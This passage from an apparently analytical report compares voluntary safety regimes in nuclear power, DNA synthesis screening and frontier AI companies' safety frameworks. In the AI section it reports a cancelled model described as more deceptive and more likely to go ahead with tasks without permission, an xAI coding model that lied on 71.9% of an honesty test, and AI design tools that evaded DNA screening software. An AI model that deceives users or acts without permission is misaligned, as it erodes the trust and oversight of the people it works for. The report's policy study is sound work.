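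The record can't show how far the risk has fallen. The chance of seeing no accidents would be about 41% if the rate were one per 5,000 reactor-years and about 80% if it were one per 20,000, so the present risk could be at either level.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every utility joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they did in studies of Responsible Care. The NRC also reformed itself after the accident and set up a separate enforcement office. Operators gained experience, and owners had a growing commercial reason to keep plants running. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that MIT researchers modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that it had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This supports INPO's claims about reliability but provides less evidence about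 very rare accidents.

Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are much more intrusive than the NRC's and credited INPO with the industry's high level of safety. The regulator's testimony is some evidence that INPO works, but Nieh was also using the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections, so he had an interest in praising INPO.

The industry's history only allows a comparison between mandatory rules alone and stronger rules combined with INPO, because INPO has never operated without mandatory rules. Under the rules alone, the industry had a meltdown in 1979, after a few hundred reactor-years. It has not had another since regulators strengthened the rules and the industry created INPO.

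### What INPO missed and who has not joined

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of its pressure vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining, roughly three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back water at more than 2,000 psi. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water as Three Mile Island did, but much faster.

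INPO had been inspecting the plant throughout those years. The leak left visible deposits of boric acid and rust, and other plants had already had cracks in the same part of the reactor. The owner had put off properly cleaning and inspecting the lid. The NRC also missed the corrosion. In late 2001 it was preparing to order an inspection by the end of the year, but it let the plant keep running until mid-February 2002. In 2004 INPO issued its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which an industry advisory group had developed with INPO's staff.

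Two sets of inspectors are a safeguard only if they make different mistakes. At Davis-Besse, both sets relied heavily on what the owner told them, so they could make the same mistakes.

INPO also had unusually favorable conditions. The NRC could close any plant. There were few utilities to persuade, with 26 members in 2010 and 22 by 2025. In 1979 most utilities were local monopolies with state-regulated prices, so a utility lost no customers by telling others how it had fixed a pump. Some now compete to sell electricity, yet sharing has continued, which suggests that the lack of competition mattered more for starting INPO than for sustaining it.

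Those conditions may no longer hold as new companies enter the industry. Nine firms were taking part in a federal pilot program for new kinds of reactor in 2026, and Camacho found that only one belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit while the NRC's rules for very small reactors remained unclear. Most of the nine had never built a reactor, so they had no experience of what INPO could do for them, but an accident at one of them could still damage the older utilities' reputation.

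The federal oversight that backs up INPO may also be getting weaker. In March 2026, Nilsen reported an NRC proposal to cut its annual inspection hours by 40%, although the inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. An NRC employee said federal inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed. The government had also relied on the offshore oil industry's safety program instead of issuing a rule, and the program's coverage shrank as the threat of a rule faded. INPO is much stronger than that program, but Peach Bottom is a reason to doubt that it would work as well without federal oversight.

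### An INPO for AI

Several writers have proposed a similar body for frontier AI. David Victor, a public policy professor on INPO's advisory board, makes the case in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). He separates two jobs that people tend to call regulation: learning about new risks and how to avoid them, which INPO does, and imposing binding rules and penalties. He thinks experts from AI companies could do the first job by inspecting one another's work. In Live Science, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organizational disasters, proposes that companies evaluate each other's models before release and agree on limits for certain capabilities, with the state enforcing the arrangement in the background.

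Having few companies is the easiest condition to meet. Victor notes that a consortium of a few firms could cover most of the frontier AI market. But new AI developers generally don't need permission to train a model, whereas a nuclear utility needs a license to start a reactor. Victor would begin with the big firms working in the United States and expand later, and warns that with delay there could be more firms to persuade, including in China.

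It is less clear that one AI company's accident would ruin the rest. Bhardwaj thinks that AI companies are already one another's hostages, and Trout expects a large AI accident to set back the whole industry. But a frightened public might blame one careless company and move to a rival that seemed safer, so the rival would benefit from the accident. Trout also raises the possibility that governments would rescue AI companies because they consider them vital to the economy or national security, and a company that expects a rescue has less reason to monitor the others.

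Competition is a more serious obstacle. Two-thirds of an INPO inspection team work for other utilities. An AI company that let in a similar team would reveal its methods to rivals, and Victor doubts that many firms would lend out their key people. He suggests hiring concerned engineers at good salaries instead. This would protect secrets better, but the inspectors would gradually lose touch with a field that changes much faster than reactor operation. Companies would also need to be sure that a safety agreement did not break antitrust law.

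INPO's inspectors know fairly well what a good plant looks like. They compare a small number of reactor designs, and they can count emergency shutdowns and measure workers' radiation doses. AI inspectors would have no comparable record of how small failures relate to catastrophic ones. A grade from 1 to 5 would depend much more on opinion, so an executive could more easily dismiss a bad one. Shared reports of accidents and near misses would help build such a record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that researchers have studied nuclear incident reporting for this purpose and are generally optimistic about borrowing from domestic nuclear safety rules.

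The largest gap in AI self-regulation is the lack of a credible threat of government intervention. Victor thinks that the American government has lost the ability to make such a threat, and calls this perhaps AI's biggest problem. Bhardwaj also accepts that private oversight without public authority can turn into a cartel or a public relations exercise. If no official could stop it, an AI company in Philadelphia Electric's position could ignore its peers indefinitely. The review describes one arrangement in which private auditors check companies' management and security under public supervision, while a public body carries out the most critical safety tests itself.

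Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up to work together on safety, is very far from being an INPO, and he would start with insurance. His plan would make catastrophe cover compulsory and bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned. This would encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL, which could inspect its members and pay for safety research. If five equal members shared a $20bn loss, each would pay $4bn even if another member had caused the accident, so each would have good reason to care about the others' precautions. Trout does not think sharing losses after a disaster would be enough, because reactor owners had that arrangement from 1975 and did little with it. A mutual would charge premiums from the start and could raise a careless developer's premium before an accident.

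## Genetic engineering since 1975 and the screening of DNA orders

Biologists restricted their own experiments in 1974, before genetic engineering had hurt anyone, whereas nuclear utilities began to inspect one another only after a frightening accident. The disaster the biologists feared has not happened in the half century since, so it is hard to tell whether their precautions prevented it or whether it was never likely.

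### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. They mostly used E. coli, a species that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and multiply. Unlike a bad medicine, a bacterium that is spreading from person to person can't be recalled, so it was hard to put an upper limit on the harm it could cause.

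Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, met with a small group of colleagues in April 1974 to discuss the danger. In July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments until an international conference could assess them. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request covered experiments with animal tumor viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied.

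Complete coverage with no penalty is remarkable, but the circumstances made it easier to achieve. The pause lasted about seven months, and scientists who broke it would have had to reveal that to publish their results. Commercial pressure was also only beginning. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one of the experiments that alarmed biologists also encouraged entrepreneurs, but nobody had a product to sell yet.

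About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They agreed to let most of the research resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's risk, and to keep the ban on the most worrying work. One precaution, "biological containment", was to use strains of E. coli too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists also pressed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set safety levels for different experiments.

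### Guidelines that did not bind companies

The NIH issued its guidelines in 1976. They prohibited some experiments, and for the rest they specified how secure the laboratory and how weak the bacteria had to be. A university laboratory that ignored them could lose its federal grant. Companies that took no NIH money generally followed the guidelines by choice, but they faced no penalty for ignoring them, and the NIH had no authority to check. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to explore every way of getting all sectors to comply.

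The guidelines were therefore a voluntary standard, but the government had a strong means of enforcing them at universities, which depended on its money, and hardly any in industry.

### Why Congress passed no law

By the spring of 1977, a law looked close to certain. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that Congress would control the research in some way, though how broad and strict the law would be remained open. That March, the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977) heard testimony from the NIH's director on three bills in one afternoon. The public was nervous. The scientists had expected Asilomar to calm people, but Time reports that it set off scare headlines.

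The scientists who had raised the alarm then changed their minds. In April 1977 Roy Curtiss, who had helped originate the guidelines, circulated a long letter setting out evidence that they were too strict. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that Berg and others also concluded that they had greatly overstated the danger. It adds that 137 delegates to a scientific conference in June signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill. Reason is a libertarian magazine and disliked the bill, but the science reporter Walter Sullivan gives much the same account in *Legislative the Laboratories*, describing an intensive effort by some of the original critics to prevent the strictest provisions.

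The bills' supporters also disagreed about who should be in charge. Universities wanted a federal law that would override stricter state and city rules, because a single city could otherwise ban the work. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened this provision. A committee chairman then asked one of the university's lobbyists to write a replacement. The House bill that came out of committee in 1978 had a strong override, but Kennedy's bill did not. The NIH's director personally endorsed one of that year's bills, but Congress never passed any of them.

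Disputes of this kind are common, and a disaster can lead legislators to act despite them, as the elixir deaths may have done in 1938. In 1978 there were no deaths, and the best-informed witnesses said the danger had shrunk.

### Whether the guidelines worked

The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s and relaxed them further in the early 1980s. These changes make the record more informative than safe years alone would be.

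Suppose that uncontrolled experiments would have caused a disaster in 5% of years, and that the strict guidelines cut this to 0.5%. The chance of five years without a disaster under those guidelines would then be about 98%. Harmless experiments would also have caused no disaster, so five safe years are weak evidence about whether the experiments were dangerous. But if relaxing the rules had brought back the full 5% risk, the chance of no disaster in the next 20 years would have been only 36%. No disaster occurred in those years, while many more laboratories took up the work.

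Ordinary recombinant DNA work was therefore probably much less hazardous than scientists feared in 1974. The record is weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, because the rules for those stayed stricter. It also does not show that the moratorium was foolish, since the moratorium delayed research by a few months and nobody knew at the time how large the risk was.

The episode is evidence for flexible rules. The NIH could relax its requirements as the evidence came in, without asking Congress. If Kennedy's bill had passed in 1977, scientists might have spent years trying to amend a statute written for a danger that most of them no longer believed in. Amodei has a similar worry about early AI legislation. Flexibility might have helped less if the new evidence had pointed to greater danger, because the NIH could tighten its rules for grant holders but not for companies.

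### Companies that make DNA to order

The concern today is less about accidents than about customers who intend harm. A biologist can now send a company a DNA sequence as text and receive the physical DNA by mail. In 2002 researchers in New York built poliovirus from synthetic DNA without a sample of the virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier.

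Nobody was hurt in either case. But Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, think it likely that DNA companies took the Guardian story as a warning that one bad sale could hurt them all. The nuclear utilities had been in the same position after Three Mile Island. In the summer of 2006, seven companies formed a consortium because they wanted common safety practices and wanted sensible regulation in place before anything went wrong. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

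In 2009 two groups of companies proposed competing standards for screening DNA orders. One, drawn up by a mainly German association, required a human expert to examine suspicious orders. The other, from GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, relied on software alone. The software-only standard was faster and cheaper, but critics thought it weaker than the screening many companies already did, and its sponsors dropped it within months. Competition on cost did not lower the standard here, perhaps because the argument was public and the companies' reputations were at stake.

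That November, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Under its protocol, members should compare every gene order with databases of dangerous organisms and have an expert review any match. They should also check who the customer is, refuse or report suspicious orders, and keep records for eight years.

The American government chose a voluntary approach as well. Its biosecurity advisory board had recommended mandatory screening standards in 2006, but a group of federal agencies preferred guidance, which would be easier to update and would not need a new regulator. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when the technology changes. The Department of Health and Human Services published the guidance in 2010 as *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers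 of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*. Epstein and colleagues report that some people in the industry thought it set a lower standard than companies had already accepted.

The consortium did update its rules more quickly. It revised its protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024, while the government took 13 years to replace its guidance.

Federal rules restrict who may have the most dangerous pathogens and, in some cases, their genetic material. Making smallpox virus without permission carries a sentence of 25 years to life. A company could therefore be liable for supplying the wrong customer, although no law required it to check.

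### Coverage, cost and competition

Screening coverage looks much better among large companies than across the whole industry. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones were inconsistent. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. The large Chinese manufacturer BGI belongs to the consortium, although China has no national guidance on screening.

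A standard that covers most of the market protects less against deliberate misuse than its coverage suggests. When the danger is an accident, a standard that covers 90% of an industry can remove most of the risk, as in the earlier example of 20 firms. But a customer who means harm has a reason to look for a seller that doesn't ask questions, so firms that don't join the standard matter more here than in any of the earlier cases.

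Screening costs members money mainly because it takes up skilled people's time. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KBIA, a public radio station in Missouri, that software can do most of the screening, but a highly paid employee has to investigate near matches. The cost of an investigation stays roughly fixed, while the price of making genes has fallen by more than a factor of ten since the mid-2000s. Public estimates in dollars are hard to find, but if an investigation cost $150, a figure invented for illustration, it would be 5% of a $3,000 order and 50% if the same DNA later sold for $300.

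A company that doesn't screen DNA orders can charge less and deliver sooner. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the DNA company executive Jason Gammack concedes that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that a provider that doesn't screen may win the business. He wants Congress to require screening. This is a fairly pure case of the competition problem, because a company that screens bears the whole cost while almost all the benefit goes to people who never buy DNA.

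Gammack's position also suits companies that already screen, as regulation suited the large antitoxin makers in 1902. Mehta and Hopkins favor binding rules but warn that large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. They suggest public technical standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small manufacturers would not need to build their own systems.

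### How well the checks work

A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research center, found widespread voluntary compliance with the federal guidance. But Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers placed test orders with 38 companies. Nearly all of them, including 12 members of the consortium, supplied DNA that the researchers believed good screening should have stopped. The consortium called the study misleading and said its members had correctly screened both the orders and the customer.

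Interviews with 18 companies, published the same year, found that they took customer checks seriously but varied considerably in how they screened. The interviewers blamed this variation on the lack of standard oversight. In 2025 a team that included Microsoft and two DNA manufacturers found that AI design tools could defeat some screening software. The team helped develop an update that caught 97% of the problem sequences in a second test.

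These results suggest that companies can join the standard without applying it well, as happened under Responsible Care. They don't show how much danger the public is in. Some biologists think screening is largely symbolic, since legitimate laboratories already have safety committees, and turning DNA into a working pathogen takes practical skill that is hard to learn from instructions. If they are right, the scarcity of that skill has done more than screening to prevent a disaster. But Epstein and colleagues think AI models may reduce the expertise that misuse requires, which could weaken this protection even if no company lowers its standards.

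The 1970s record cannot settle this. Biologists then could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, and the NIH could relax its rules in stages. But there is no comparable way to measure how many people want to misuse DNA, or how many of them screening has deterred.

### From guidance to funding conditions

In 2024, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, no country required companies to screen DNA orders, 17 years after the American advisory board had recommended it. The United States was planning a step between voluntary screening and a legal requirement. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for a screening framework, which the White House published in April 2024 and revised that September. Researchers with federal life sciences grants would have to buy DNA only from suppliers that followed it. The NIH had also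 used grant conditions to put pressure on universities in 1976, but the new condition was meant to change companies' behavior as well.

The framework required little proof of compliance. Suppliers declared that they complied, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told them they could choose their own screening software. Federal agencies were supposed to develop tests for the software but had not done so by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order on AI.

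The purchasing rule was due to begin on April 26, 2025. Nine days later Trump signed an order on biological research that called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, with better enforcement, and for a plan to extend screening beyond federally funded work. The deadlines for both passed with nothing published.

For the next year and a half it was unclear which guidelines applied. Epstein and colleagues treat the order as having rescinded the 2024 framework, and found that academic researchers were confused about which ones still held. In its notice, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's ASPR promised only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. As late as October 2026, Ram (2026) warned companies in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter stage of the old framework would begin on October 13 without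 the guidance they needed to carry it out.

The replacement came on November 5, 2026, and is considerably tougher. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, describes the main changes. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also test the suppliers themselves. The policy covers DNA sold by mail and machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

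The policy takes effect in stages until October 2027, so in late 2026 it was official but not yet fully in force. NIST's part also depends on available funding.

Its reach is wide but incomplete. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. The standard is still voluntary for that supplier, which is the kind a malicious customer would prefer.

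### What is law and what is only proposed

| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol | Members of the consortium | Voluntary, since 2009 |
| California purchasing law | The state university system, as a buyer | In force since 2022 |
| US funding policy | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | Issued in November 2026, in full effect from October 2027 |
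| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Companies selling DNA in the United States | Bills before Congress |
| British guidance | Nobody | Voluntary, since October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | Companies making or selling DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |

The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for suppliers. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as introduced on August 31 and referred to committee. A third bill, H.R. 3029, would support voluntary standards instead. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents it as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation".

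The European proposal is the strictest of these measures. Mehta and Hopkins report that it would require national governments to audit suppliers and allow fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. A bill in New Zealand would also make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. The British guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023 and has no comparable penalty.

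Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. They attribute the increase to the pandemic, fear of AI-assisted weapons, growing concern about foreign weapons programs, and an industry that was asking for rules. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from scientists, technologists and former White House officials, added to the pressure in June. This is an imperfect example of governments acting before a disaster, because the increase followed COVID-19, although ordered DNA did not cause the pandemic. The count also overstates progress because it includes letters, reports and bills that never passed.

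Governments have therefore moved towards mandates without waiting for a catastrophe, but slowly, and mostly through measures that do not need legislation. The American policy is an executive measure that a later president could rewrite, as happened to the 2024 framework. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bipartisan bills and pass the result early in 2027. The current bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

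## AI companies' safety promises since 2023 and how far they were kept

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made safety commitments at the White House. In May 2024 sixteen companies from several countries went further at a summit in Seoul, promising not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks tolerable. Neither set of commitments was legally binding. Models have become far more capable since then, so the companies' record comes closer than most cases to testing the threshold claim within a single industry.

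### The promises of 2023 and 2024

At the White House, the companies agreed to test models before release, with help from outsiders, and to share what they learned about safety. They agreed to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it), to let outsiders report flaws, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Nine more companies signed later. The commitments mostly did not specify how much testing or security was enough.

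The Seoul promise was more demanding. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it would keep the risks below them, and not develop or deploy the model if it couldn't. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework covering this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Many companies waited until close to the deadline. Wildeford, writing from Paris, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. xAI's was a draft, which it did not replace with a fuller version until August. By December 2025 four more companies had signed the commitments, bringing the total to 20, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists only 12 that had published a framework. The other eight were therefore about ten months late. Two of them, Mistral of France and Z.ai of China, still had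 no full framework in mid-2026.

### How a framework works

The Seoul promise was about risk, but nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so most companies test what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) defends this as a compromise, because capability is a less direct measure than risk but much easier to test, and a better guide to danger than the amount of computation used in training. The companies then make what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", which require a company to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain ability.

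For example, under Anthropic's framework as it stood in 2025, the company first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than earlier ones. If so, it ran a fuller assessment, in which testers tried to get the model to do dangerous things, such as seriously helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. They also tested versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because someone who stole the model could remove that training. Finally, staff estimated whether the model might cross a threshold before the next round of tests.

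*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a summary of company frameworks, explains that Anthropic paired each threshold with safeguards and had to pause if a model crossed the threshold before they were ready. Anthropic also had to treat a model as above the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

Few of the frameworks are this specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe", and most companies write that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause.

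### What outsiders have measured

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House promises. The Longterm Wiki gives average scores for five areas.

| Promise | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety research | 71% | 2 |
| Have testers try to make models misbehave | 62% | 3 |
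| Mark AI-generated content | 48% | 6 |
| Let outsiders report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 11 |

OpenAI scored 100% on both testing and outside reports, while Anthropic had the best score for protecting model weights, at 75%. Companies did best on promises that also brought them publicity. But the low security scores may partly reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely shows exactly how a company ran a test or whether it withheld bad results.

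Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the 12 frameworks that followed Seoul against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but they compare AI companies with industries that have managed risk for decades. A more telling result is that a company could have scored 54% just by copying its rivals' best practice on each point. The scores measure only what companies promised, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework.

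The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers singled out Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

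Axios cautions in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes several prominent critics of the industry. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. The objection is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised.

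Voluntary standards have the weakest coverage in China. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. Only nine models had results published at or before launch. The developers may have run tests without publishing the results, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. But DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments and have published no safety framework, so they are non-joiners.

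### How the frameworks changed

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most detailed study of revisions, collects every public version of the 12 companies' frameworks. For the seven companies that had published at least two comparable versions, it traces each commitment from one version to the next and records whether the company strengthened, weakened, moved or removed it. This table includes some of the most important changes.

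| Company | Earlier position | Revised position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards did not depend on what rivals did | It may adjust them if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | It would continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation is at its discretion |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | One threshold was a large acceleration of AI research, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | The threshold is a large acceleration from "historical rates" |
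| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No provision for comparing risk with competitors | The extra risk relative to competitors' models can affect the decision to release |
| xAI, 2025 | Outsiders would test its safeguards | It no longer commits to having outsiders do this |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It would pause on its own if safeguards were not ready | It has no such duty, and some measures are now recommendations to the whole industry |

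Across all the revisions, 230 of the 306 significant changes to existing commitments (about 75%) weakened, moved or removed them. That figure excludes unchanged commitments and the 173 that companies added. Zhu's data imply that the earlier versions contained about 537 commitments, of which companies weakened, moved or removed 43%, strengthened 14% and left 43% much as they were. If the additions count as improvements, slightly less than half of all significant changes were for the worse. A simple count can mislead in either direction, however, because a promise to pause matters much more than a promise to publish a summary.

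The companies' own announcements failed to identify 30% of the significant changes and gave only a general hint of another 34%. They were less likely to identify changes that weakened commitments than ones that strengthened them. OpenAI's list of 12 changes, for example, did not mention the one about outside research and government access. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for its largest one, in 2026. It did explain that revision at length, including why it had dropped the promise to pause. xAI explained none of its revisions.

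Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. He counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the share counted as weakened from 75% to 70%, so the rule doesn't account for the result.

### The claim about nine of twelve companies

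In September 2026, The Business Times reported in a caption in *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew. The caption gives no source. It may be a garbled version of a finding Zhu published the same month, that weakenings outnumbered strengthenings in nine of 12 revisions. Those nine revisions came from fewer than nine companies, since Anthropic made two of them and xAI made three.

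Zhu's data can't support the claim about companies, because only seven had published versions that he could compare. Six of those seven (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) made at least one revision that weakened more commitments than it strengthened. Meta was the exception. Many of these changes did not involve thresholds, and Zhu did not try to establish whether competition caused them.

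### Promises that companies kept or strengthened

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* notes that Anthropic therefore acted as if the model had crossed it, and released it with stricter safeguards than any earlier model had. The framework required this, and the safeguards cost money and inconvenienced some users. Other developers also announced in 2025 that new models had triggered their early warnings.

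Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a handful of trusted organizations because the model was so good at finding security flaws, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That fall, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as ordinary business. A model that misleads its users is also a bad product, which weakens the cancellation as evidence of self-restraint.

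Some frameworks have become stronger. Google DeepMind's 2026 revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, and Meta's added 57. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with adopting numerical thresholds but noted that xAI did not specify what would happen if a model crossed one.

xAI's framework of August 2025 set a 50% limit on how often a model could lie in a standard honesty test. A week later, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Model Republic argues that such models are, if anything, more dangerous, because they are more likely to act on their own. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time.

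In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If the companies follow through, the evaluators will be able to check many things they now have to take on trust.

### Whether rising capability explains the retreat

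If companies became less willing to keep their promises as their models became more powerful, later revisions should weaken those promises more than earlier ones did. The evidence is mixed. In revisions before 2026, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in revisions since then. At Anthropic the share rose from 82% in its first major revision to 93% in the 2026 one, but at Google DeepMind it fell from 71% to 38%. The companies with the most capable models also don't have the worst records. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the Future of Life Institute's ranking, and companies with less capable models are at the bottom.

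The pledge to pause fits the threshold claim better. It placed almost no burden on companies in 2023 or 2024, when no model was close to the thresholds. In 2025 models began to set off early warnings, so companies faced a real prospect of having to stop. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their clauses about competitors that year, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026. Anthropic had kept its promise to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, which was a much smaller burden than stopping. The pattern suggests that companies keep precautions unless doing so would stop them from competing.

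Competition is therefore the most likely direct cause, with potency making it worse. Competition can undermine voluntary standards for minor hazards too, but it matters more when safety requires a company to stop altogether. The new clauses are unusually good evidence because in them the companies say that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, although OpenAI later postponed its sale to concentrate on safety.

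A change of government may also have weakened the companies' promises. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI in January 2025. According to an opinion article published by ArcaMax, the new administration also proposed to cut the budget of NIST, the federal standards agency, by more than 40%, and later to override state AI laws. British drug companies and American oil companies seem to have cooperated best with voluntary schemes when they expected a law, so a weaker threat of regulation could have made AI companies less cooperative. But the new president can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's first major revision of its safety policy came out in October 2024, while Biden was still president, and weakened far more commitments than it strengthened.

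Unclear wording helps explain why it is so hard to catch companies breaking their promises, more than why they retreated from them. xAI's framework was vague enough that the company could argue its limit did not apply to a coding model. A promise only to "consider" a pause is also very hard to break.

The evidence can't fully separate these causes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) has the same difficulty in its comparison of six ways of governing AI, which range from those for criminal sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The most capable systems had the weakest oversight, but they were also governed by rules that companies had designed for themselves. Better evidence would come from a company that kept a promise that hurt its business while rivals were catching up, or from one that dropped its promises when no rival threatened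 it.

### The companies' defense

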